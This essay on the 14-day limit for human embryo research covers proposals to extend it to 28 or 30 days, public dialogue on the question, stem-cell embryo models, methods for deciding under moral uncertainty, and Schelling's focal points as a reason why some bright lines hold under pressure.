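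Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, goes further in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She doubts that the rule was ever a moral constraint. She suggests it may have been only a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept, signalling that some things were off limits to scientists when they couldn't do them anyway.

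Smajdor is right about the years before 2016. In that year, though, two teams, one in Cambridge and the other at Rockefeller University in New York, reported growing embryos for 12 or 13 days. Both ended their experiments because of the limit, even though it is only a guideline in the United States. So the rule, though easy to accept at first, has since stopped at least some experiments that scientists could have continued, which is hard to explain if it was never more than a symbol.

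The more lasting difficulty is that the rule began to restrict research and to attract demands for change at almost the same time. According to Cavaliere, scientists and ethicists responded to the 2016 experiments by publicly calling for a longer limit, arguing that the research was beneficial and now possible. But being able to do research is no reason to allow it, and it is an especially poor reason to move a limit that was meant to stop scientists once they were able to go further.

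The benefits are a better reason, but Parliament had never said how large they would have to be. A regulator can easily get agreement on a limit far beyond what anyone can currently do. The regulator would be wise to decide at the same time what evidence would justify moving the limit, before anyone has an experiment waiting on the decision.

### The calls for a later limit

The first British review after the 2016 experiments was a Nuffield Council on Bioethics workshop, whose cautious conclusions appear in the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*. Participants thought that longer culture might eventually bring large benefits, but they saw no particular reason to expect rapid progress and doubted that Parliament would change the law without a much clearer scientific case. Warnock took a similar view. Although scientists had persuaded her that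 even two or three more days could teach them a surprising amount, she urged them to make full use of the days they already had, because she feared that reopening the law might undo everything achieved since 1990.

Many laboratories follow the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which used to list growing embryos past 14 days among the things no one should do. In 2021 the society removed this from the list without setting a new limit, and recommended that reviewers consider each project separately where the law allows it and the public supports it. This changed nothing for British scientists, because the Act still applied to them. But in a country that relied on the guidelines alone, the society had replaced a bright line with a standard.

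In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended extending the Dutch limit from 14 days to 28, according to *Human embryo research*, an article by the law firm Bristows. A consultation paper from Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) also set out a case for doubling the limit. In 2025 a group of scientists published a plan in *Nature* for reaching 28 days.

The 28-day figure is based on when researchers can get tissue from other sources. From about 28 days, they can sometimes study tissue that women donate after a miscarriage or an abortion. They have almost no tissue from between day 14 and day 28, a period they call the "black box" of human development. Greely's proposal, described earlier, uses the same reasoning but assumes the shortage lasts four or five weeks, which would allow a limit as late as 35 days.

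On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a maximum of 30 days. Its main new marker is the closure of the neural tube, which is normally complete by about day 28. If part of the tube stays open, the child may have spina bifida. A 28-day limit would stop research at about the time scientists could see whether the tube had closed, which probably explains the two extra days. The Council also wants to let researchers study the first organs as they form.

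| Last day of research | Event or reason | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | Implantation begins | Some witnesses to the Warnock inquiry |
| 11 to 14 | Implantation ends | US Ethics Advisory Board, Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| 14 | The primitive streak is about to form | Warnock Committee |
| 17 | The nervous system begins to form | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
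| 28 | Some donated tissue becomes available | Health Council of the Netherlands |
| 30 | The neural tube has closed | Nuffield Council on Bioethics |
| 28 to 35 | Donated tissue is no longer very hard to obtain | Greely |

In 1984, the primitive streak mattered because it was supposed to reveal something about what an embryo is. Witnesses to the Warnock inquiry treated the beginnings of the nervous system as a reason to stop, in case the embryo might feel something. The Nuffield Council, by contrast, treats a later stage of the same process, the closing of the neural tube, as a reason to continue, because scientists want to watch it and could learn from it.

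Under the Council's proposal, 30 days would be the maximum, but researchers would not get it automatically. Those who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a time limit for their particular project, and the HFEA would make that limit an enforceable condition of the licence. A team studying how the embryo's three layers form might get 20 days, for example, and would break the terms of its licence by continuing to day 21. This again combines a fixed upper limit with case-by-case judgement below it. The project limits should keep most embryos well short of 30 days if the HFEA is strict, but they will make little difference if nearly every applicant asks for 30 and gets it.

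### What the public thinks

The Nuffield Council tried to find out what people would accept before it made its recommendation. It worked with Sciencewise, a British programme for consulting the public about science, to commission a series of public discussions, which Sciencewise describes in *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025). First, 129 people from 21 groups took part, including people with relevant personal experience and people whom researchers seldom consult. Then about 100 people, chosen to reflect the British population broadly, met six times in February and March 2026. They heard from specialists in science, ethics, law, regulation and faith, and discussed whether to keep the rule, set a new fixed limit or judge each project separately.

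The organisers did not ask for a vote, but by the end participants had agreed on five principles, including that there should be a fixed limit. Most supported a limit in law but differed about where to set it. They also wanted research to have a clear scientific or public benefit, and they wanted strong and open oversight, better treatment of embryo donors, and regulation that could respond to new discoveries, above all about when an embryo might first feel pain. They regarded the capacity to feel pain as a red line for research.

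In LifeNews' *UK Scientists Want to Kill Unborn Babies With Beating Hearts* (2026), Right to Life UK, which campaigns against embryo research, complains that nobody asked the participants whether they supported 30 days. It also quotes the Council's report, which says that many participants saw the existing rule as a strong basis for public acceptance of the science. The article is openly partisan, but it is right that the dialogue gives no direct support to 30 days over 14. Most participants did want a numerical limit, which counts against the stem cell society's approach.

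LifeNews also reports that 97% of the 4,563 members of the public who answered one question in the HFEA's consultation opposed changing the law. That question was about letting ministers alter rules such as the 14-day limit through secondary legislation, without a new Act. People could reasonably oppose this and still favour a later limit. Respondents to official consultations are also self-selected, and the results can depend heavily on who responds. According to the same article, only 91 of the 782 other individuals and organisations who answered the question were opposed.

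A 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people had very different results, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025). It found that 48% favoured extending the limit to 28 days, 19% wanted to keep the existing limit, 10% wanted to ban embryo research and 23% did not know. Most had probably never thought about the subject before. The poll is a better guide to general opinion than the consultation, though the dialogue better shows what people think after learning about the research. None of the three shows a settled majority for 30 days.

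### Whether to move the line

Most people who defend the 14-day limit today do not claim that day 14 has special moral importance. Cavaliere argues that the rule is valuable because it is a compromise. People in a democracy have to live under the same law while holding different views about embryos, and a rule that takes account of several views helps keep the public's trust in science. An argument based only on medical benefits considers just one of the views the compromise was meant to accommodate. A 2025 defence in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, also relied on the rule's clarity and on public trust.

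This is a good reason not to move the limit merely because scientists ask. But a compromise depends on what each side gives up, and that has changed since 1984. Scientists gave up nothing they could use at the time, but now they give up the chance to study a period in which serious birth defects begin. A compromise may deserve another look when one side's sacrifice has grown this much, provided that the other side takes part in the discussion.

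Chan compares the limit to a fence that lets people safely examine the ground on the other side before deciding whether to move the fence. A limit that can move won't necessarily keep moving, and some limits should move. Her examples include laws that denied women the vote and laws that banned interracial marriage, and few people would now want those laws back. She would want an early and thorough discussion with many different publics before any change. She thinks a modest extension, such as to 28 days, would leave scientists a long way from growing anything like a viable human being in a laboratory.

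In *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule* (2021), Blackshaw and Rodger reply to Sophia McCully's proposal to extend the limit to 28 days. They object that opponents of the original rule predicted an extension, so allowing one could damage trust however strict the new regulations were. McCully argues, drawing on the philosopher Elselijn Kingma, that keeping an embryo in a dish past day 14 takes nothing away from it, because nobody could successfully implant it by then and so it has no prospect of becoming a person. Blackshaw and Rodger answer that the same reasoning would allow research on fetuses of 20 weeks or more if scientists learned to grow them outside the womb. This is a strong objection to the argument about potential, but a person can support a 28-day limit without relying on that argument.

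Blackshaw and Rodger's discussion of twinning supports the existing limit less than they suggest. Embryos may very rarely become conjoined twins as late as day 21, which by the Warnock Committee's reasoning might justify another week of research. But a rival theory proposed in 2013 holds that identical twins form when the fertilised egg first divides. If that is right, individuality begins almost at once and the limit should be far lower than 14 days. Blackshaw and Rodger add that the great majority of embryos would never split, so an individual may be present much earlier anyway.

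If the rule depended on twinning, a new laboratory result about twinning could move the limit to day 1 or day 21. Few of the rule's supporters would accept either change on those grounds. Twinning helped persuade people to agree on 14 days, and they still agree on that limit even though they have lost much of their confidence in the twinning argument.

#### Who could accept 30 days

A 30-day limit would need a different group of supporters. It should satisfy people who care only about pain. Blackshaw and Rodger cite a recent argument that some experience of pain may be possible from 12 weeks. The older estimate was 24 weeks, and 30 days is nearly eight weeks before the earlier of these. But a 30-day limit would lose the wider safety margin of the 14-day rule, which doesn't depend on knowing when pain begins because the embryo has no nervous system at that stage. By 30 days the embryo has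 the beginnings of a brain and spinal cord, so supporters would have to rely on evidence that these cannot yet produce any feeling.

A 30-day limit may be acceptable in some religious traditions. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that Jewish sources treat 40 days as an important point, when the soul is first present, and that many Islamic commentators place the arrival of the soul between 40 and 120 days. It warns that this does not mean all research before day 40 is acceptable, since the purpose of the research also matters in both traditions. Christians who believe that life deserves protection from conception cannot accept either a 14-day or a 30-day limit.

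The people most likely to stop supporting the limit if it were extended are those who accepted 14 days because they thought no individual existed before then. People who saw the limit as a promise might also object. An extension could therefore win majority support, but from people with a narrower range of moral views than those who supported the 14-day rule.

#### What the extra days would bring

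Supporters of an extension say it could help researchers make IVF more successful and understand miscarriages and birth defects. Norah Fogarty of King's College London told the Science Media Centre that scientists have to study the stages at which these conditions arise, which means going past day 14. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute also welcomed the proposal as a chance to study how the embryo takes shape and how organs such as the heart develop.

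Smajdor replies that scientists' earlier promises of cures for all sorts of diseases from embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. The public learns about the likely benefits from the scientists who stand to gain most from the research. This is a reason to have such claims checked independently, though a promising line of research doesn't become worthless because others were oversold.

Blackshaw and Rodger caution that findings after day 14 might not apply to real pregnancies, because an embryo in a dish may differ from one in the womb. They also wrote in 2021 that research on days 7 to 14 was still at an early stage. That point was persuasive then, five years after the culture experiments, but it is weaker now that ten years have passed.

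Researchers also need embryos, and patients have been donating fewer. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, donations to research after IVF in Britain fell from about 17,000 in 2004 to 675 in 2019. Patients don't seem to be the main obstacle, since 58% of the 188 surveyed in 2017 said they would rather give spare embryos to research than have the clinic discard them. But a clinic without an arrangement with a research team is unlikely to mention the option. Better arrangements for donation would help research on both sides of day 14, and they could be made without Parliament first changing the limit.

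The scientific case for going past 14 days is stronger than it was in 2017, and Parliament would not be breaking the rule if it changed it openly. The weak point of the 30-day proposal is that the closing of the neural tube is a reason to let research reach about day 30, but not to stop it there, because scientists will always want to see how the next organ forms. Greely's reason, as noted earlier, includes an end point. Parliament could more easily refuse the next request if it adopted both reasons, allowing research until the neural tube has closed and stopping it then because scientists have another source of material.

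### Embryo models

Scientists can now also study early development without using an egg or a sperm. Under the right conditions, human stem cells arrange themselves into structures that resemble parts of an early embryo, and sometimes nearly all of it. These are called stem-cell-based embryo models. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported that, after roughly eight days of growth, its models resembled embryos about 14 days old.

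The 14-day rule does not fit such models. Chan notes that it is unclear whether the legal definition of an embryo covers them, and that they have no "day zero" to count from. The scientist might start from the day she took the cells out of the freezer, or the day they first clustered together. But the cells can skip stages that an ordinary embryo passes through, so counting from either day does not measure development. A model could reach the equivalent of day 20 in less than two weeks.

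British judges have dealt with a similar gap before. The 1990 Act defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". After scientists cloned animals by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg, an anti-abortion group argued that the Act would not cover a cloned human embryo, because it would not be created by fertilisation. The House of Lords disagreed in 2003, reasoning that Parliament had meant to regulate all live human embryos outside the body and had mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other way to create one. That reasoning is harder to extend to embryo models, because judges would first have to decide whether a model is a live human embryo.

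In 2016, the stem cell society applied the 14-day limit to any organised embryo-like structure with the potential to develop into a human organism. This test is hard to apply because, as Chan says, scientists can find out whether a structure has this potential only by letting it develop, possibly beyond the point at which the rule would require them to stop.

In 2017, John Aach and colleagues proposed another approach, which ignores both age and potential and sets limits by features that might matter morally, such as the capacity to feel pain. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) presents an ethical framework by Naomi Moris and colleagues that addresses the same question. Such limits track what people care about more closely than a count of days does. But they bring back the problem Warnock wanted to avoid, because experts would have to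 decide in each case whether a feature had appeared, and a scientist could always argue that it had not.

The Nuffield Council has recommended separate legislation that would distinguish stem cell-based embryo models from embryos in law. PET's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation* sets out the proposal, which includes measures to stop anyone from transferring a model into the reproductive tract of a woman or an animal, and to prevent the development of models that can feel pain or have awareness, if that ever becomes possible. An inspector could easily enforce the ban on transfer because transfer is a single visible act. The rule about pain would be much harder to apply because no test can show whether a model feels pain.

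Separate rules would also be hard to justify if a model eventually behaved exactly like a 20-day embryo, except to someone who values embryos for their origin in human reproduction rather than for their potential or features. Researchers cannot avoid the dispute by using only models, because they have to compare a model with real embryos to know whether it is accurate, and hardly any embryos past day 14 are available for comparison.

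Since 2024 British researchers have had a voluntary code of practice for research on embryo models. Under the code a committee reviews projects, but no single time limit applies to all models. Growing a model that resembles a 15-day embryo is probably not a crime in Britain, although keeping a human embryo for 15 days is.

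## Ways of reasoning to a cutoff under moral uncertainty

Suppose a regulator has to recommend a limit for embryo research and doesn't know which view of the embryo's moral status is right. She already knows the biology, so learning more of it won't help. Philosophers have proposed several methods for making such a decision, most of them in the last few decades. An invented example makes them easier to compare.

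The regulator can ban the research, allow it for 14 days or allow it for 28. She divides her confidence among three views and, for each view, scores every option as a believer in that view would. Each score represents how strong the reasons are for choosing that option, which *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) calls its choiceworthiness.

| View of the embryo | Confidence | Ban | 14 days | 28 days |
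|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full moral status from conception | 0.2 | 0 | −100 | −110 |
| B: moral status grows with development | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| C: moral status requires sentience, the capacity to feel | 0.3 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

### Acting on the likeliest view

The simplest method is to follow the view she finds most likely. That is View B, so she chooses 14 days. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that this method gives consistent choices over time and does not require comparing one view's scores with another's.

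But the answer can depend on how she counts the views. Suppose she realises that View B is two views, one on which moral status grows steadily and one on which it grows in steps. Both favour 14 days, and she gives each a confidence of 0.25. View C, at 0.3, is now the most likely view, so the method recommends 28 days, even though she is as confident as before that 14 days is right. She can avoid this problem by choosing the limit most likely to be right, which is still 14 days.

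Neither version accounts for how much is at stake. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes someone who is 60% confident that eating meat is fine and 40% confident that it is as bad as cannibalism. If she only slightly prefers the taste of meat, eating it seems reckless, but both versions permit it.

Gustafsson (2022) gave up the method in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* because of a different problem. Suppose a regulator is split evenly between two views and expects a report that will raise her confidence in one of them to 60%. She will then choose between a bold policy and a cautious one. The cautious policy will score 4 under both views, while the bold one will score 5 under the view the report supports and 1 under the other. If she follows the likelier view, she will choose the bold policy whichever view the report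 supports.

However, if either view is true, the report has a 60% chance of supporting it. Always choosing boldly is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 under each view, while caution is worth 4. If she follows the method, she adopts a plan that is worse than caution under both of the views she takes seriously.

### Weighing each view by confidence

MacAskill and colleagues recommend scoring each option under each moral view, multiplying each score by the decision-maker's confidence in that view, adding up the results for each option and choosing the one with the highest total. They call this maximising expected choiceworthiness.

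14 days: (0.2 × −100) + (0.5 × 20) + (0.3 × 20) = −4

28 days: (0.2 × −110) + (0.5 × 10) + (0.3 × 40) = −5

A ban has the best score, 0, even though she is 80% confident that some research should go ahead. That isn't absurd, since a hunter who is 80% sure that the shape in the bushes is a deer still shouldn't shoot.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should treat moral doubt and doubt about facts the same way. They imagine someone who is unsure whether a chicken counts as a person in the moral sense. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat.

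Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, rejects this approach. In her view, someone who is in fact morally required to do something should do it, even if they think it might be deeply wrong. Otherwise, she argues, holding a false moral view would excuse wrongdoing. Harman may be right about blame, but regulators still need a way to decide when they can't tell which view is true.

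A more practical objection is that a view with enormous stakes can decide the result even if she has little confidence in it. If a 14-day limit scored −10,000 under View A, a confidence of about 1 in 500 in that view would be enough for a ban to win. If destroying an embryo were infinitely wrong, any confidence above zero would be enough. But she should also give some tiny chance to a view on which blocking medical research is infinitely wrong, and the calculation then gives no answer because the two infinities have no meaningful total.

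MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same problem arises with doubts about facts, such as a small chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They think nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution there either. This is a fair defence of their theory, but it doesn't help the regulator.

She also has no obvious way to check that the three views' scores are in the same units. Multiplying every View A score by 0.7 would not change View A's ranking of the limits or the relative gaps between them, but it would make 14 days win. Multiplying by 0.4 instead would make 28 days win. The choice of units can therefore produce any of the three answers.

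Finding a common unit is hard even for closely related theories. Utilitarians count every gain in wellbeing equally, while prioritarians give more weight to gains for people who are worse off. MacAskill and colleagues consider a prioritarian who measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. For someone who has lived 16 years, nine more are worth 1 unit to the prioritarian (√25 − √16) and 9 to the utilitarian. For someone who has lived 64, they are worth about half a unit to the prioritarian but still 9 to the utilitarian. A common unit that makes the two theories agree on one case therefore makes them disagree on the other. MacAskill and colleagues still think that many comparisons between theories make sense, partly because people have intuitions about them.

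### Putting the views on a common scale

Another approach is to give views equal influence for equal confidence, without looking for the true unit. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating every view's best option as equally good and every view's worst as equally bad. If the best scores 1 and the worst 0, then under View A the ban scores 1, 14 days scores 0.09 and 28 days scores 0. The corresponding scores are 0, 1 and 0.5 under View B, and 0, 0.5 and 1 under View C. Weighted by confidence in each view, the totals are about 0.20, 0.67 and 0.55, so 14 days scores highest.

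With a confidence of 0.3 in View B and 0.5 in View C, 28 days scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.57. If her confidence in View A stays at 0.2, the answer changes when her confidence in View B falls below about 0.38. Few people could say whether their confidence in a moral view was 0.35 or 0.40.

MacAskill and colleagues object that Lockhart's scale depends only on the extremes. They imagine someone who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion lives of agony, and 1% confident that lying is always absolutely wrong. If Lockhart's scale is applied to every choice she could face, a single lie is as bad as 10 billion lives of agony, so she shouldn't lie even to a murderer who has come for her family.

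For views that have no common unit, they prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how widely a view's scores are spread. In the embryo example this still gives 14 days. Some views may only rank options, without measuring how far apart they are, and an absolute prohibition is perhaps best understood this way. For these, they use the Borda rule from voting theory, which gives an option a point for each alternative ranked below it and subtracts one for each ranked above it. A view that only ranks options can't overwhelm the others by assigning enormous stakes.

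On all these scales, adding an option nobody wants can change the winner. Suppose someone proposes a 60-day limit that scores −120 under View A, −80 under View B and 10 under View C. It is worse than 28 days under every view. But View B's scores now run from −80 to 20, which shrinks the gap between 14 and 28 days on its 0-to-1 scale from 0.5 to 0.1. The totals become 0.68 for 14 days and 0.77 for 28, so 28 days wins. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing an extreme limit that he doesn't expect anyone to adopt.

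As a remedy, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the scale without any option that is worse than some alternative under every view. This would exclude the 60-day limit, but it would not answer Gustafsson's objection, which also applies to the Borda rule and to scaling by variance.

### Parliaments and bargains

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining that the views send delegates to a parliament, though he offered this only as a metaphor. Newberry and Ord (2021) worked out the idea in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each view gets delegates in proportion to the regulator's confidence in it, so here View A has 20, View B 50 and View C 30. The delegates bargain and then vote.

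The delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group could win such a lottery, so every other group has a reason to offer it something. View A's delegates, for example, might agree to vote for 14 days in return for a cap on the number of embryos that scientists use. In fact, there is no lottery, and the option with the most votes wins. The delegates can believe otherwise only because they are imaginary.

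Newberry and Ord describe Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The view she finds most likely, at 40%, counts only human welfare and favours the pie. The linguine is most likely to be permissible, at 50%. They think her parliament would probably choose the curry, which few delegates would put first but none would strongly oppose.

The main weakness of this model is that its result is hard to predict, because it depends on the voting rule and on what the delegates would offer one another. The authors admit that specifying these details may be about as hard as designing an ideal government. Majorities can also go round in a circle, preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. This is less of a danger for time limits, because they lie along a single scale and most people like a limit less the further it is from their favourite. Without any deals, 14 days would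 beat a ban in this example by 80 votes to 20 and would beat 28 days by 70 to 30.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the debate with a formula from bargaining theory, the Nash solution. For each option, the regulator works out how much better it is, on each view, than the disagreement point, which is what would happen if the talks failed. She raises each gain to the power of her confidence in that view, multiplies the results and chooses the option with the highest product. Doubling all of one view's scores doesn't change which option she chooses, so she doesn't need a common unit across views.

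No real talks are taking place, so nothing settles what would happen if they failed (the disagreement point), but the result depends on it. If the disagreement point is each view's own worst result, 14 days beats the other two limits. If it is a ban, the ban stays, because any research is a loss under View A. The other two limits would also stay if she started from them, since each is the best option under one of the views.

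The formula can also recommend a lottery. If each view's worst result is the starting point, the highest-scoring option is a 12% chance of a ban and an 88% chance of a 14-day limit, which no parliament is likely to enact. The answer can also change if the regulator negotiates over several decisions together, such as the time limit and the rules for donating embryos. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of the weighing method, but they leave the question open in the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

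| Method | Confidence 0.5 in B, 0.3 in C | Confidence 0.3 in B, 0.5 in C |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest view | 14 days | 28 days |
| Weighing the raw scores | Ban | 28 days |
| Each view scaled from 0 to 1 | 14 days | 28 days |
| Each view given equal variance | 14 days | 28 days |
| Rankings only (Borda) | 14 days | 14 and 28 days tie |
| Bargaining from each view's worst result | 14 days | 14 days |

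In this example, the line depends on the method and the weights. The scores are invented, so the fact that 14 days often wins is no evidence for the real limit. It often wins because it ranks first under View B and second under the other two, and most of these methods favour a good second choice. A regulator who already knew which limit she wanted could probably find a respectable method that produced it. Any regulator who publishes such a calculation should also publish the results of the other methods and the weights at which the answer changes.

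### One person's doubt and a society's disagreement

Suppose two towns each have 100 people. In the first, everybody shares the regulator's doubts and gives View A a confidence of 0.2, View B 0.5 and View C 0.3. In the second, 20 people are certain of View A, 50 of View B and 30 of View C. The proportions are the same, but the second town's problem is disagreement between people rather than uncertainty within each person.

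If the first town agrees on a method, everyone can accept the result, because it follows from doubts they all share. In the second town, a calculation that gives View A a weight of 0.2 won't persuade the 20 people who are certain of it, because they don't think it has a 20% chance of being true. The size of a group also doesn't show how likely its view is to be right, since a view held by a fifth of the public may be almost certainly true or almost certainly false.

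MacAskill and colleagues point out that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. A regulator may drop a theory from her private calculation because she finds it implausible, but if she ignores a fifth of the public, she owes them an explanation. People, unlike theories, can also exaggerate. If officials asked campaigners to score the limits from −100 to 100, each group would have a reason to give its favourite 100 and everything else −100. Rescaling the answers to run from 0 to 1 would not remove the exaggeration.

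### What a divided public can accept

The rival approach starts from the public's disagreement instead of the regulator's doubts. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that intelligent people reasoning in good faith will still reach different moral conclusions. He therefore thought the state should base its most fundamental laws on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, describe a broader principle developed from this idea, under which a government may enforce a law only if it can justify the law to every reasonable person.

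If justifying a law to someone means showing them that it is the best available, no embryo limit passes, because each limit is the favourite of only some people. The philosopher Gerald Gaus proposed a lower standard, that the person should find the law better than no law at all. Believers in View A could then accept a 14-day limit as better than none, though, as argued earlier, a regulator shouldn't mistake this weak kind of acceptance for agreement. They could also accept a 28-day limit for the same reason, so this standard can't decide between the two.

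Other supporters of the principle count fewer people as reasonable. Excluding those who believe View A would make the embryo limit easy to justify, but it would not persuade them.

They also disagree about which reasons count. Some allow only reasons that all reasonable people share, such as relieving disease. Others let people accept a law for their own reasons. The second view fits the 14-day rule better, since the Warnock committee found a limit that people could accept for different reasons.

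Barrett and Schmidt connect the two approaches by asking whether someone who is morally uncertain should want governments to follow the principle. They tentatively answer that it deserves considerable weight, but that a government may override it when the moral stakes are high. This is of limited help with embryos, because people disagree partly about whether the stakes are high.

Their distinction between rules and single decisions is more useful because it applies the earlier argument for bright lines to moral uncertainty. For example, a government might do best to follow a rule against torture even if torture would be justified in some cases.

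Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, expects less agreement than Rawls did. He observed that people often agree on a result, and on modest reasons for it, without agreeing on the theory behind it, and he called such cases incompletely theorized agreements. One of his examples is the US Sentencing Commission, which had to set the lengths of prison terms in the 1980s although its members disagreed about the purpose of punishment. It started largely from the average sentences judges had been giving.

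An agreement of this kind lets officials set a number without first resolving a philosophical dispute, but it gives them little guidance when circumstances change. The supporters of the 14-day rule never had to agree on why day 14 mattered, so officials can't work out from the rule how to treat embryo models. Starting from past practice also carries over any flaws in it.

A compromise is harder to reach, because each side knowingly accepts a law that it thinks is worse than an alternative. Philosophers disagree about whether people ever have a moral reason to compromise, rather than only a pragmatic one. Simon May argued in 2005 that disagreement alone doesn't give them one. If a legislator is right about abortion, for example, his opponents' sincerity doesn't make their policy any better. Daniel Weinstock replied in 2013 that democratic institutions represent people imperfectly, and that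 a winning side can partly make up for this by making concessions. May's argument is strongest when applied to a legislator who has no doubts. A legislator who thinks the other side may be right has a moral reason to compromise even if Weinstock is wrong.

A regulator can use both approaches, for different jobs. The methods for moral uncertainty can help her test her own reasoning before she consults anyone, by showing which limits are worse than another under every view and which of her assumptions decides the result. In the embryo example, the raw scores favour a ban only if she keeps View A's scores at more than 0.8 of their stated size, so she most needs to examine how she scales those scores.

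When she consults the public, she should ask people which limits they could tolerate as well as which one they want, as radiation regulators separate tolerable doses from acceptable ones. She should also ask for their reasons, because two groups may accept the same limit for reasons that will later lead them to disagree. She can then look for a limit that most groups could tolerate and publish the reasons several groups share. If she recommends 14 days, she should tell believers in View A plainly that the law overrides their view.

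## Why some lines hold under pressure and others move

A regulator who sets a 14-day limit still has to keep it. Somebody will ask for day 15, and one more day will look harmless, as it does at every step of the heap argument. She can refuse more easily if everyone involved already expects the limit to stay the same.

### Focal points

The American economist Thomas Schelling studied how such expectations form. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes puzzles that he gave to pairs of people who could not communicate. In one, each person claims a share of $100, and neither gets anything if the claims add up to more than $100. People can solve this by claiming $50 each. An equal split is a focal point, an option that people expect each other to settle on because it stands out. It isn't necessarily fair, since one person may be much poorer than the other.

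Extra information can move a focal point or hide it. When pairs had to divide a $25 tax and knew each other's incomes, they tended to split it in proportion to income, $15 and $10. When the question also mentioned family size and spending habits, most went back to an equal split. Schelling notes that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can exploit this by introducing rival definitions until no outcome looks obvious.

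Focal points also matter when people can talk. A negotiator who has demanded 60% can retreat to 50% and stop there, but if he retreats to 49%, the other side will assume he will keep retreating. Troops can fall back to a river and make a stand there, but if they fall back a mile past it, nobody will know where to expect them to stop. The reason for stopping at such a place may be weak, but its defenders can always ask where else the retreat would end.

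Nuclear weapons are Schelling's most important example. "No nuclear weapons" stands out as a limit in a way that no particular size does, because the possible sizes form a continuous range. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so a rule allowing small ones would have made sense if destruction were all that mattered. But a country that used even a small one would destroy the expectation that neither side would use any, and the two sides might not find another limit in time.

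*An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling's (2005) Nobel lecture, describes how American leaders treated the taboo on using nuclear weapons. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, called the distinction between nuclear and other weapons false and wanted to remove the taboo. By 1964 President Johnson was citing "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use as a reason not to start. Each year of restraint had made it easier to expect restraint the next year.

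Schelling also warns that people who dislike a limit may attack it when little depends on it, so that it will be weaker when they need to break it. Dulles seems to have had this partly in mind when officials discussed dropping atomic bombs to help the French at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam. Opponents of using nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours had the same worry. The explosions might have been useful, but the world would have got used to them.

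This history doesn't prove that one breach would have ended the taboo. Schelling admits that nobody knows, and that a second Hiroshima might have strengthened it. Fear of retaliation also gave the superpowers another reason not to attack each other. The better evidence for the taboo comes from wars against opponents without nuclear weapons. In Afghanistan, for example, the Soviet Union accepted a humiliating defeat without using its nuclear weapons.

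Police and courts can keep a limit in force despite many breaches. Drivers exceed the 80-milligram alcohol limit every night, and people don't conclude that the law has collapsed. Expectations about whether a limit will hold matter more between governments, because no court can reliably compel them to comply, and among the legislators who can change a domestic limit.

The puzzle about dividing $100 also suggests an easy test for a proposed limit. A regulator could ask each of her advisers separately to write down the number they expect the others to write. If their answers are scattered, she should expect trouble defending whichever number she picks. If they agree, she has found a limit that people may be able to hold, though it could still be a bad one.

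### Binding one's later self

Sometimes the person who draws a line will later want to move it. Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, imagines offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi could give the money to charity and would still be very peaceful, so he accepts. He is willing to take five pills in all, but no more.

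But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of his original reluctance to kill, and he is comfortable with falling to 90%. At 90% he is comfortable with 85%, and he eventually becomes a murderer, which the original Gandhi would have refused to become for any sum.

Alexander's solution is a "Schelling fence", a focal point that someone commits to defending before the pressure starts. Gandhi could swear to stop at five pills. If he doesn't trust his oath, he could give his most valued possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The friend is the better safeguard because the pills don't change the friend's values. A company that sets limits on its own AI systems and can rewrite them whenever it likes has made a promise that nobody else can enforce.

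A stopping place also has to stand out. Someone playing a computer game at midnight will always prefer ten more minutes to stopping now. He does better to treat the choice as stopping at midnight or playing until dawn. This works for midnight but not very well for 12:10, because 12:10 doesn't stand out.

But one exception doesn't always lead to others. Several European countries have banned Holocaust denial for years without going on to ban unpopular religions or parties. Alexander suggests that tradition has made this exception a focal point of its own. A narrow exception may therefore be fairly safe if people can easily tell it apart from the next one, but a general willingness to make exceptions is not.

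### How a first step leads to a second

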